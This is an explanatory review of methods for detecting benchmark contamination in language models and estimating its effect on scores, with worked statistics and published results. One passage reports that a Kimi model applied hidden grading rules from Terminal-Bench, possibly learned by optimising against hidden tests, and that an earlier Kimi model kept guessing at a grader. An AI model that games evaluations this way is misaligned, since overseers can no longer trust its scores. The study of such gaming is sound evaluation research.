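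Short runs of matching words cause false alarms. The seven-word phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the same corpus, so a search for seven-word runs would flag problems that share only a stock ending. Shared sources also cause false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training data that includes Wikipedia will match those passages, even if it doesn't contain the questions.

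Searching for long runs of matching words causes fewer false alarms but misses paraphrases. One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, is to work out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white ones. A website could reorder the sentence and change most of the words without changing the answer, and a search for matching 15-word runs would miss that version, as it would a translation.

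A model that has memorised a test may still fail reworded versions of its problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on exact copies of the MATH test, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. These models scored about zero on reworded versions of the problems, so they had memorised the wording and little else. The largest had 344 million parameters, and a more capable model may be better at connecting a reworded problem with one it remembers.

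Some benchmark creators put a canary string, a long random code, in every file to make the benchmark easier to find in training data. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the code, which a model that wasn't trained on it has almost no chance of guessing. The canary fails if someone copies the questions without it. It can also cause a false alarm, because a web page about the benchmark may include the code but none of the questions.

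Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to trust the developer's own search for test data. Oren and colleagues point out that these searches can fail because of bugs and often cover only a few benchmarks.

### Unusually probable wording

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so an unusually low loss on a test is a sign that the test was in the training data.

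Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect by training otherwise identical models on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test. They fitted a curve to the losses of the clean models and estimated that no amount of training on the clean data would bring the loss below 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had losses below this limit, including models trained on only one copy. The limit resembles the performance ceilings described earlier, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to small models.

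The single copy of the test also made up a large share of the smallest model's training text, about 0.2%, whereas in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens it would be about one ten-millionth. An outside evaluator also has no otherwise identical model trained without the test to compare against, so a low loss may only mean that the test uses simple or common language.

The Min-K% score tries to correct for this by looking only at the words that surprise the model most. Most words in any question are easy to predict, but an unseen question usually contains a few that are not, such as an unusual name or number. A model that has memorised the question can predict those too. The score is

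Min-K%(x) = average of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.

Suppose a question has 20 tokens and K is 10, so the score uses the two least likely tokens. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the score is about −6.2. If it has memorised the question and gives them 0.3 and 0.5, the score is about −0.9.

The evaluator still has to decide what score is suspicious, usually by comparing the test with text that the model can't have seen. If the comparison text is newer or covers different subjects, the scores will differ for those reasons. Anand cites several studies in which methods of this kind did little better than chance once the researchers removed such differences.

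### The order test

Oren and colleagues need no comparison text because they compare the benchmark with shuffled versions of itself. Many benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model should assign that order no higher probability than any other unless it trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which.

The evaluator joins the questions in their published order and adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens. They then do the same for m random shuffles of the questions and calculate

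p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1).

For example, if the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 3/100. For a model that wasn't trained on the test, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 versions, so it has a 3% chance of ranking in the top three. The calculation doesn't depend on how easy the questions are, because every version contains the same ones.

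The p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so reaching one in a billion would take a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into sections, or shards, and shuffle the questions within each. For shard i, they calculate

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).

In a clean model, these differences average zero. With r shards, the test statistic is t = s̄ / (σ / √r), where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences across shards. If 50 shards have a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is about 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.3%. A small difference in favor of the published order can produce a tiny p-value from a few thousand calculations if it is consistent across shards.

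Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text plus ten test sets, most with 500 to 1,000 questions. The sharded test gave p-values of 2 × 10^−11 or less for every test set that appeared at least ten times in the training data. It missed all three that appeared only once, and detection became reliable at around four copies.

The test can raise a false alarm if the published order isn't arbitrary. A file may number its questions, sort them by topic or put near-duplicates side by side, and even a model that never saw the file will then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, a collection of 57 subject exams. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files in models that could not have trained on them, because the models were either older than MMLU or trained only on medical abstracts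 and papers.

The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except one. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQUAD, groups questions about the same passage. A model might assign a higher probability to that order because related questions are adjacent, even if it never saw the benchmark, so the test also needs to be run on a model known not to have trained on XQUAD.

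Oren and colleagues ran such a control when they tested four public models on eight benchmarks. Apart from signs of mild exposure to MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science exam ARC-Easy. They advised caution because one result of that size among about 30 tests is at the edge of significance. They also asked benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before publication and say so, which would remove the main source of false alarms.

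The order test needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also detects only copies that keep the published order, so it can miss a model that trained on the same questions scattered across many web pages.

### Completing a half-shown question

An evaluator who can see only a model's outputs can give it the first part of a question and check whether it writes the rest. Anand cites a result by Wu and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of those problems, but did so for almost no problems that appeared after its release.

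When a model is given the start of a test question and asked to complete it, evaluators either require an exact match with the original or accept a high score on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Both methods can wrongly suggest that the model saw the question in training, because the start of a question may largely determine its end. Anand measured this with seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems were newer than all the models.

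When the models saw 80% of a 2026 problem, they completed it exactly in 6.2% of cases. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that was left to complete. When the models saw 60% or less, they completed no AIME problem exactly, but the ROUGE-L rule still flagged 2.1% at 60%.

The length of the remainder made a large difference on MATH-500 too. With 60% of the problem shown, the ROUGE-L rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Stock phrases accounted for 21% of the flags, fewer than Anand expected. More often, the last words repeated a quantity that the problem had already defined.

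Anand's remedy is to give the same half-question to models from other families. If they can also complete it, the ending is predictable. Counting only the problems that the other families generally failed to complete reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The rates for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. The remaining gap is evidence that the Qwen model had seen some of the problems, unless all the other families had seen them too.

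Liu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, that even a word-for-word completion doesn't prove that the text itself was in the training data. The model might, for instance, have assembled it from near-copies and overlapping fragments. A completion therefore isn't proof that a developer trained on the benchmark file. This matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model had an unfair advantage, since near-copies of a test question can provide one.

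A variant hides a passage in the middle of the text. *DVBench* (2026), a test of agents that check chip designs, hid 120 passages from its own task specifications and gave each of four models one guess at each passage. The models recovered few of them, which the paper treats as evidence that the risk of contamination is low. This method suits specifications newly written by experts, because their exact wording is hard to guess.

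### Marks planted before release

Benchmark creators can make later detection more reliable by planting a random mark in the test before publishing it. Because the mark is random, they can calculate how often a model that was not trained on the test would match it by chance, as with the random answer keys described earlier.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to put a detectable signal in the wording of test questions. The benchmark's creators have a language model rephrase every question, using a secret key to determine which tokens it favours at each point. The rephrased questions read normally but use favoured tokens slightly more often than they would by chance. A model that trains on them picks up the same slight preference, which someone with the key can measure.

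Suppose the key favours half of all tokens, and the evaluator checks a model's predictions at 10,000 separate points. A clean model should choose a favoured token about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If the model chooses a favoured token 5,200 times, the p-value is about 0.00003.

The paper's p-value is the probability that a model with no training on the benchmark would show at least this much preference for favoured tokens. The paper mistakenly describes it as an upper bound on the probability that the model has not trained on the benchmark. That probability also depends on how many models are contaminated.

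The method's main weakness is that the watermark is faint. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested the watermark at moderate strength with four copies of the benchmark in the training data. The p-values were 0.61 and 0.13, so the test did not detect the benchmark. A stronger watermark would be easier to detect but would distort the questions more. The rephrasing model and the suspect model also have to divide text into tokens in the same way, because the key works on tokens.

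STAMP also rewords each question with a watermark, but it makes several versions, publishes one and keeps the others private. The evaluator checks whether the suspect model assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones. In the same experiment, this test gave statistically significant p-values. Like the order test, STAMP compares the published text with alternatives that a clean model should treat alike.

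The trap questions in DyePack, described earlier, give stronger evidence. In one demonstration, Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of a test with questions that contained a trigger phrase and an arbitrary label. Before training on the test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted label on 9.2% of these questions, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. After one training pass through the test, it gave the planted label on 97.5%.

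The method also works for questions with free-text answers. The creators define K groups of possible answers, for example by how the answer begins, and randomly assign one group to each trigger phrase. With B phrases, the probability that a clean model matches at least τ of the assigned groups is

P(at least τ matches) = Σ (B choose i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = τ to B.

Cheng and colleagues used six phrases and ten groups on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They detected every contaminated model with a false-positive rate of 0.127%, which is the probability that an uncontaminated model would produce at least four matches out of six by chance.

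For older tests, which carry no such marks, evaluators have to rely on traces that nobody planned.

### Whole questions that were not in the prompt

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much clearer trace in some base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers usually test one by giving it a few solved examples and then a new question. They stop the model once it has answered, because otherwise it tends to invent more questions in the same format.

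Qin and colleagues removed the usual stopping rules, let each model keep writing until it reached its output limit, and compared every question it wrote with the benchmark, excluding the question they had asked and the solved examples in the prompt. A match counted only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They allowed differences in spacing and capitalization but no paraphrases. For coding problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program didn't count.

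They tested four public base models from Chinese developers on 20 benchmarks. For eight of these benchmarks, the table shows the share of the test set that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek) | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
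| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one run, ERNIE answered HumanEval's problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their solutions, including a misspelling from the original, "examble". In another run, it answered an OpenBookQA question and continued through the test in order, reproducing 14 of the next 15 questions in full.

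This is stronger evidence than half-question completion because the prompt contains no part of the matching question. A model that could predict each word of a text with 70% probability would have about a 6% chance of getting eight remaining words right, which is why short endings cause false alarms. Its chance of reproducing a 100-word question would be about 3 in 10^16, and it would first have to start on the right subject. Liu and colleagues' objection is also much less plausible here, because a model that pieced questions together from fragments would be unlikely to present them in the benchmark's order, with the original misspelling.

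ERNIE's results on HumanEval and HumanEval+ also suggest that it memorized specific text. HumanEval+ has largely the same problems, but with more tests and revised reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval with the original solutions but only 6.1% of HumanEval+.

Qin and colleagues warn against counting WinoGrande results as a sign that the test was in the training data, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models scored between 12.6% and 14.4% on it, including the two that reproduced little from other tests.

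The strict matching rule matters for benchmarks with short questions. When Qin and colleagues compared only the question text, the models matched between 0.9% and 4.7% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. When they also required both answer options to match, every rate fell to zero.

The results show that ERNIE and MiMo trained on test questions and answers, but not why. HumanEval and GSM8K have been public since 2021, and copies may enter a training corpus by accident. Careful filtering can remove most of them, as the low rates for DeepSeek and Tencent suggest. The 0% results are less informative, since a model can have memorized a question without writing it out in this kind of run.

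### Grading rules that the model never received

An agent's behavior can show signs that its training data included a benchmark's hidden tests as well as its questions. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete on a computer's command line, then runs tests that the agent can't see. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired tasks from version 3.0 and removed those that had become too easy, which means many of its tasks were not new.

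Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research examined how Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, approached these tasks. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker reported on 3 November 2026 that in 23.3% of attempts the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment, with each model attempting 63 tasks once. An automatic judge checked the attempts for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read during the task. It found them in nine of K3.1 Pro's attempts (14.3%) and one of K3's (1.6%). If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. The replication is also consistent with the original figure, because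 nine cases in 63 attempts could reflect a true rate of about 8% to 25%.

In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro found a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation but omitted it on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such prohibition, but the hidden test accepted the answer without the correction.

The researchers also asked the models directly, by writing the opening of each model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro listed at least one hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%), and K3 did so in six (9.1%). For a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each voice.

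Some of these cases could be good guesses. Music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice, though they often differ by a note or two. Asking a model to list its instructions may also lead it to make some up. Even K3 spent a lot of effort guessing what graders wanted. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, based on 2,544 transcripts from biology tasks, found that it constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. A model with this habit will sometimes guess a real rule, and an automatic judge may mistake the guess for memory.

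Schaeffer and Räuker's strongest evidence came from editing a task's instructions to contradict a hidden rule. K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule. A model that had merely guessed the rule should have dropped it once the instructions contradicted it. The model may still be careless about unusual instructions in general. An evaluator could check this by making similar edits to requirements that no hidden test covers and seeing whether the model ignores those edits equally often.

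Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Given the comparison between the two models, the hidden rules probably entered during the additional training. The model may have trained on text that included the tests, or it may have practised the tasks while the hidden tests scored its attempts, and learned the rules by trial and error. In the second case, a search of the training documents might find nothing, because the rules would have reached the model only through its scores.

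## What does it mean when a contamination test finds nothing?

A contamination test can find nothing because the model never trained on the benchmark, or because the test was too weak to detect that it did. A negative result is stronger evidence against a leak when the test has more power. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a fifth of a benchmark leaked or that none of it did, and runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test has 80% power against a leak of that size, finding nothing reduces the chance of a leak from 50% to about 17%. If it has 10% power, the chance falls only to about 49%.

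A p-value doesn't show how large a leak must be for the test to detect it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) explains how to work this out before running the test.

### The smallest leak a test can detect

Let α be the fraction of a benchmark's questions that the model saw in training. A detector gives each question a score, which follows one distribution, P₀, for unseen questions and another, P₁, for seen ones. The score of a randomly chosen question then follows the mixture

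Q = (1 − α) P₀ + α P₁.

When α is small, this mixture is almost the same as the clean distribution P₀. The other thing that matters is how differently the detector scores seen and unseen questions. Shihab and colleagues measure this with the detector's efficacy:

e = |average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions| / standard deviation for unseen questions.

For example, a detector might flag 25% of seen questions and 10% of unseen ones. The difference is 0.15 and the standard deviation for an unseen question is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so e is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.

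A leak moves the average score by αe standard deviations, while luck typically moves the average of m questions by 1/√m standard deviations. The leak is therefore αe√m times as large as the noise. To keep false alarms at 5%, the evaluator raises the alarm only when the average is 1.645 noise units away from the clean value. To cross that line 80% of the time, the leak has to move the average by a further 0.842 units, for a total of about 2.486. Setting αe√m equal to 2.486 gives

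m = (2.486 / (αe))².

With e = 0.5, detecting a leak of half the benchmark takes about 99 questions. The detector would flag about 17 of them, compared with 10 for a clean model. If a tenth of the benchmark leaked, the test needs about 2,470 questions, and the detector would flag about 284 instead of 247. Many benchmarks are much smaller. MATH-500 has 500 questions, and the 2026 AIME set has 30.

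Solving the formula for α gives the smallest leak that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. Shihab and colleagues calculated this minimum for several efficacies and benchmark sizes.

| Efficacy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

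"None" means that the test would have less than an 80% chance of detecting even a leak of the whole benchmark.

A better way of combining the same scores can help only up to a point. Let r be the probability of a result for a seen question divided by its probability for an unseen one. The separability ρ is the square root of the average of (r − 1)² over unseen questions, and no detector's efficacy can exceed it. Shihab and colleagues proved that a test with false-alarm rate τ has power of at most

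τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

In the flagging example, ρ is also 0.5. If a tenth of a 100-question benchmark leaked, no test based on those flags could detect the leak more than about 32% of the time, and counting the flags would detect it about 13% of the time.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the exact average score on unseen questions. In practice, the evaluator estimates it from n₀ questions known to be clean, so m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n₀), which is always less than n₀. With 250 clean questions and e = 0.5, the test can't reliably detect a leak smaller than about 31%, however large the benchmark is.

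### When the formula asks for too few questions

Shihab and colleagues found that when their own formula for sample size produced small numbers, those samples were too small to detect leaks reliably. They ran 12 experiments with small open models. In each, they randomly split a collection of texts, trained the model on 700 of them and kept another 700 unseen. The two groups passed checks for comparability in nine experiments. For these nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts, which were meant to provide an 80% chance of detecting a leak of a fifth of the texts. The actual chance was between 1% and 74%.

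The formula relies on the average score following a bell curve, which is only roughly true for small samples. In the flagging example with 99 questions, the test must require at least 16 flags to keep false alarms below 5%. A model that saw half the questions would produce that many only about 68% of the time. Shihab and colleagues think a similar problem, together with a cautious significance test, explains their results, but they didn't test the two causes separately.

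They replaced the formula with a planner that simulates the test. It draws scores from texts known to be seen or unseen, builds many artificial benchmarks in which a fifth of the texts are seen, and runs the real significance test on each. It then searches for the smallest sample that detects the leak often enough, and checks that size on texts it has not used. The planner recommended 30 to 120 texts in eight of the nine experiments. On new texts, these sample sizes gave at least 80% power in six experiments and 79% in the other two.

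In the ninth experiment, the planner gave no recommended size. The formula gave 22 texts, which had 1% power because the chosen detector didn't work on new texts. The planner can also be too cautious. In an earlier pilot, it gave no recommended size even though the formula's 190 texts had 99% power.

### Detectors that recognise dates

An evaluator who overestimates how well a detector works will choose too small a sample and trust a negative result too much. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) show in *SoK* how this can happen. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen text seen in training a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Many studies used older texts as the seen examples and texts published after the model's training as the unseen ones, so a detector could score well by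 telling old texts from new ones.

Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups of texts by counting words, without querying the language model. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, it reached an AUC of 0.99, and its most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. The Min-K% score had a reported AUC of 0.74 on the same collection. Matching the texts by date didn't always help. In a set of old books with similar publication years, the classifier still reached nearly 1.0 because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its e-books.

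When Meeus and colleagues tested detectors on texts that had been divided at random before training, most of the apparent success disappeared. On six kinds of text, Min-K% had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.91, and the formula gives a recommended test size of about 750 questions for detecting a leak of a tenth of them. An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.07, which raises the recommended size to about 123,000 questions.

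*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks can give weak signals. A model trained on a huge corpus only once may retain little trace of any one text, and texts outside the training data often share many phrases with texts in it.

### How often detectors get it right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models. In most cases, 335 in all, they knew what the model had trained on. The detectors were right in 201 of these (60%), counting inconclusive results as failures.

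LLM Dataset Inference, which compares a benchmark with similar text known to be unseen, did best under ideal conditions. On random splits of the Pile, a large public training corpus, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and all four errors were missed leaks. It did worse on real benchmarks, where it wrongly indicated that three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the published training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that differences in difficulty or style between a benchmark's training and test questions caused these false positives. The method was right in 12 of 18 OLMo 2 cases, while always answering "clean" would have been right in 15.

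The same detector missed the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models tested, so an evaluator relying on it would have cleared all of them.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text, which takes a lot of data. It was right in 12 of 32 cases when it had 2,000 documents from each source, and in 23 of 32 when its text generator had trained on nearly all of them. The third detector, CoDeC, checks whether seeing other questions from the benchmark makes the model less confident. On the Pile, it reported every time that the model had trained on both the seen and the unseen splits, so half its answers were right. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve all three.

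One paper concludes that Google's Gemma 3 models probably didn't train on GSM8K's training questions, because a test called LLM Dataset Inference didn't detect them. The same test detected the questions in all three sizes of OLMo 2 and flagged every other model family in the comparison, which gives the conclusion some support. But nobody has measured the test's power on Gemma 3, so we don't know how large a leak it could have missed.

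### Leaks that leave little trace

How well a test detects contamination also depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions and compared it with an identical model trained without them, repeating this with five random seeds. Exact copies shifted the score by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, reworded questions by 0.70 and questions with scrambled words by 0.44. Training only on the answers had no measurable effect. A test of this kind could therefore find nothing in a model that had memorised the answer key.

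Later training can also remove the traces of a leak. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek trained this model further on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, and Anand found that the resulting model completed only 2.6%. It may have lost the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of the leak, so Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

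Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has a similar effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems, and tested ten detectors before and after this second stage. Every detector's average AUC fell. A detector based on the model's loss went from 0.755 to 0.613, and the best one, which compares the model with a reference model, went from 0.89 to 0.80. With more reinforcement learning, the loss detector approached 0.5, the level expected from chance.

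The model's average score was still 5 percentage points higher than that of a model given the same kinds of training without the leaked questions, so it had not simply forgotten them.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. They argue that clipping mostly discards unusual correct solutions, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. The model then learns mainly from typical solutions and becomes more confident on unseen questions, which narrows the gap between seen and unseen questions. Their experiments support this explanation, since reinforcement learning reduced the loss detector's AUC by 14.2 points with clipping and only 2.2 without it.

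A detector with an AUC of 0.613 can still be useful on a large benchmark, because weak signals add up across questions. Under the same bell-curve assumption, when the AUC falls from 0.755 to 0.613, the number of questions needed to detect a leak of half the benchmark rises from about 26 to about 150. Results were worse when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already reason at length. Most detectors did little better than guessing, because the models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen.

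If the leaked questions appeared only during reinforcement learning, the model may never have trained on a fixed solution whose probability a detector could check. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model to solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compare how its uncertainty rises and falls through the two solutions. A model that practised the problem tends to repeat the same path. This method improved the AUC by up to 30% over existing detectors, which performed close to chance. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) outperformed detectors based on outputs by examining the model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights.

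A developer could also hide a leak by training on reworded material, since many detectors look for exact wording. In the experiment with reworded questions, the trace was weaker, so a test would need about twice as many questions as it would for exact copies. Larger models and more thorough rewording could make detection harder still.

### How to make a negative result informative

A negative result is useful if the evaluator can show that the same test would probably have detected a leak of a stated size. This requires questions that the model has not seen but that otherwise match the benchmark. A benchmark's creators can provide these by writing extra questions and keeping a random selection private. For an existing collection, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the model's training data ends. When they used research papers from adjacent months,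 their word-counting classifier told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.53, much closer than before to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Evaluators can run the same kind of classifier on their own controls, as Shihab and colleagues did. In six of their early experiments, the classifier distinguished seen from unseen texts with an AUC of about 0.95, so they treated those experiments as unable to show memory and built new ones by randomly splitting a single collection.

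To measure how well the detector works, the evaluator also needs questions the model is known to have seen. The model should have seen them about as often as the suspected leak, and at the same stage of training. Meeus and colleagues tested detectors on CroissantLLM, a model whose training data included planted sequences. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.63 for sequences repeated 1,000 times, but only 0.51 for those repeated ten times. An evaluator who tested the detector only on the first group would overestimate its chance of detecting a text that appeared a few times.

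Choosing the detector, sample size and alarm threshold in advance prevents the evaluator from trying several tests and reporting only the one that found nothing. It also makes failures visible. For example, Shihab and colleagues withdrew one of their claims because it missed a target they had set before seeing the results.

The report can then state, for example, that the test covered 1,000 questions, that the detector's efficacy on matched controls was 0.5, and that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 16% or more. This doesn't rule out a smaller leak, and the test would miss one in five leaks of exactly 16%. Shihab and colleagues also devised a method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the leaked fraction, but in their trials with 512 texts that minimum was always zero, even when there was a leak. They estimate that confirming a leak of 10% to 20% would take 3,500 to 79,000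 texts in each comparison group.

Outside evaluators of closed models usually have no matched controls, so they can't measure efficacy. They can still report the smallest detectable leak for a range of plausible efficacy values, as in the table above. With limited access, they also need more questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found that its detectors needed 50 to 100 questions when evaluators could read the model's token probabilities, but about 1,000 when they could only check whether its answers were consistent.

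Closed models can also respond to a test in ways that make its scores meaningless. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) had Claude models continue a piece of text and found that the scores mostly reflected when the models stopped continuing it. The paper therefore did not treat the scores as evidence about contamination, including several zeros that might otherwise have suggested a clean model.

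## How much of the score disappears when the leak is removed?

A model that trained on a test question may gain nothing from it, because it might have solved the question anyway. An evaluator who finds a test in the training data therefore still has to work out how many points the leak added:

effect of the leak = actual score − score the same model would have had without the leak.

The score without the leak is almost always unknown, because nobody trained the same model without the leaked information. Evaluators can estimate it by testing the model on new or altered questions or by removing credit for leaked ones. Researchers can also train models that differ only in their training data.

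### Comparing an old test with a new one

A model whose score on a test depends on having seen the questions should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, and some models scored lower on it than on GSM8K.

The main difficulty with this method is that the new test may be harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 new coding tasks selected to be difficult for leading models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. A model could therefore score 80% on an older coding benchmark and 60% on this one without any leak.

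To correct for any difference in difficulty between the two tests, the evaluator gives both to reference models known not to have seen either, then subtracts their average drop in score from the suspect model's drop. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model A | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| Clean model B | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| Clean model C | 84% | 76% | 8 |
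| Suspect model | 85% | 70% | 15 |

The clean models lost an average of 9 points, so the new test seems to be about 9 points harder. The leak would account for the other 6 points that the suspect model lost. If each test has 500 questions and luck affects each score independently, the standard error of the 6-point estimate is about 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0 and 12 points.

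ConStat, a method that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, turns this comparison into a significance test. It fits a curve to the reference models' scores on the two tests instead of averaging their drops, which matters because strong models often lose fewer points than weak ones, as in the table. The curve predicts a clean model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. In the example, a clean model that scores 70% on the new test should score about 79% on the old one, so the suspect's 85% is again about 6 points too high. ConStat then resamples the data many times to estimate how much this excess varies by chance. If the standard error is 3 points, an excess of 6 points has a one-sided p-value of about 2%.

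Both versions need clean reference models. Models older than the benchmark are certainly clean, but they are often much weaker than the suspect, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. A newer model may have its own leak, which would hide part of the suspect's. If a leak had raised model B's old score by 6 points, the average drop would be 11 points and the estimated effect on the suspect would fall from 6 points to 4.

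### Changing familiar tasks

An evaluator can also alter existing tasks while keeping most of their content. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, does this with 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, which limits the chance that models trained on them. Agents also work without internet access. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match.

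In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using the same harness for the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points have at least three possible explanations. The models may have memorised the original solutions. They may have trained on many similar tasks and learned habits that fail on the altered ones, such as always naming files in a certain way. Or the altered tasks may be harder, since an extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong. Qin and colleagues had no clean reference model with which to measure this added difficulty.

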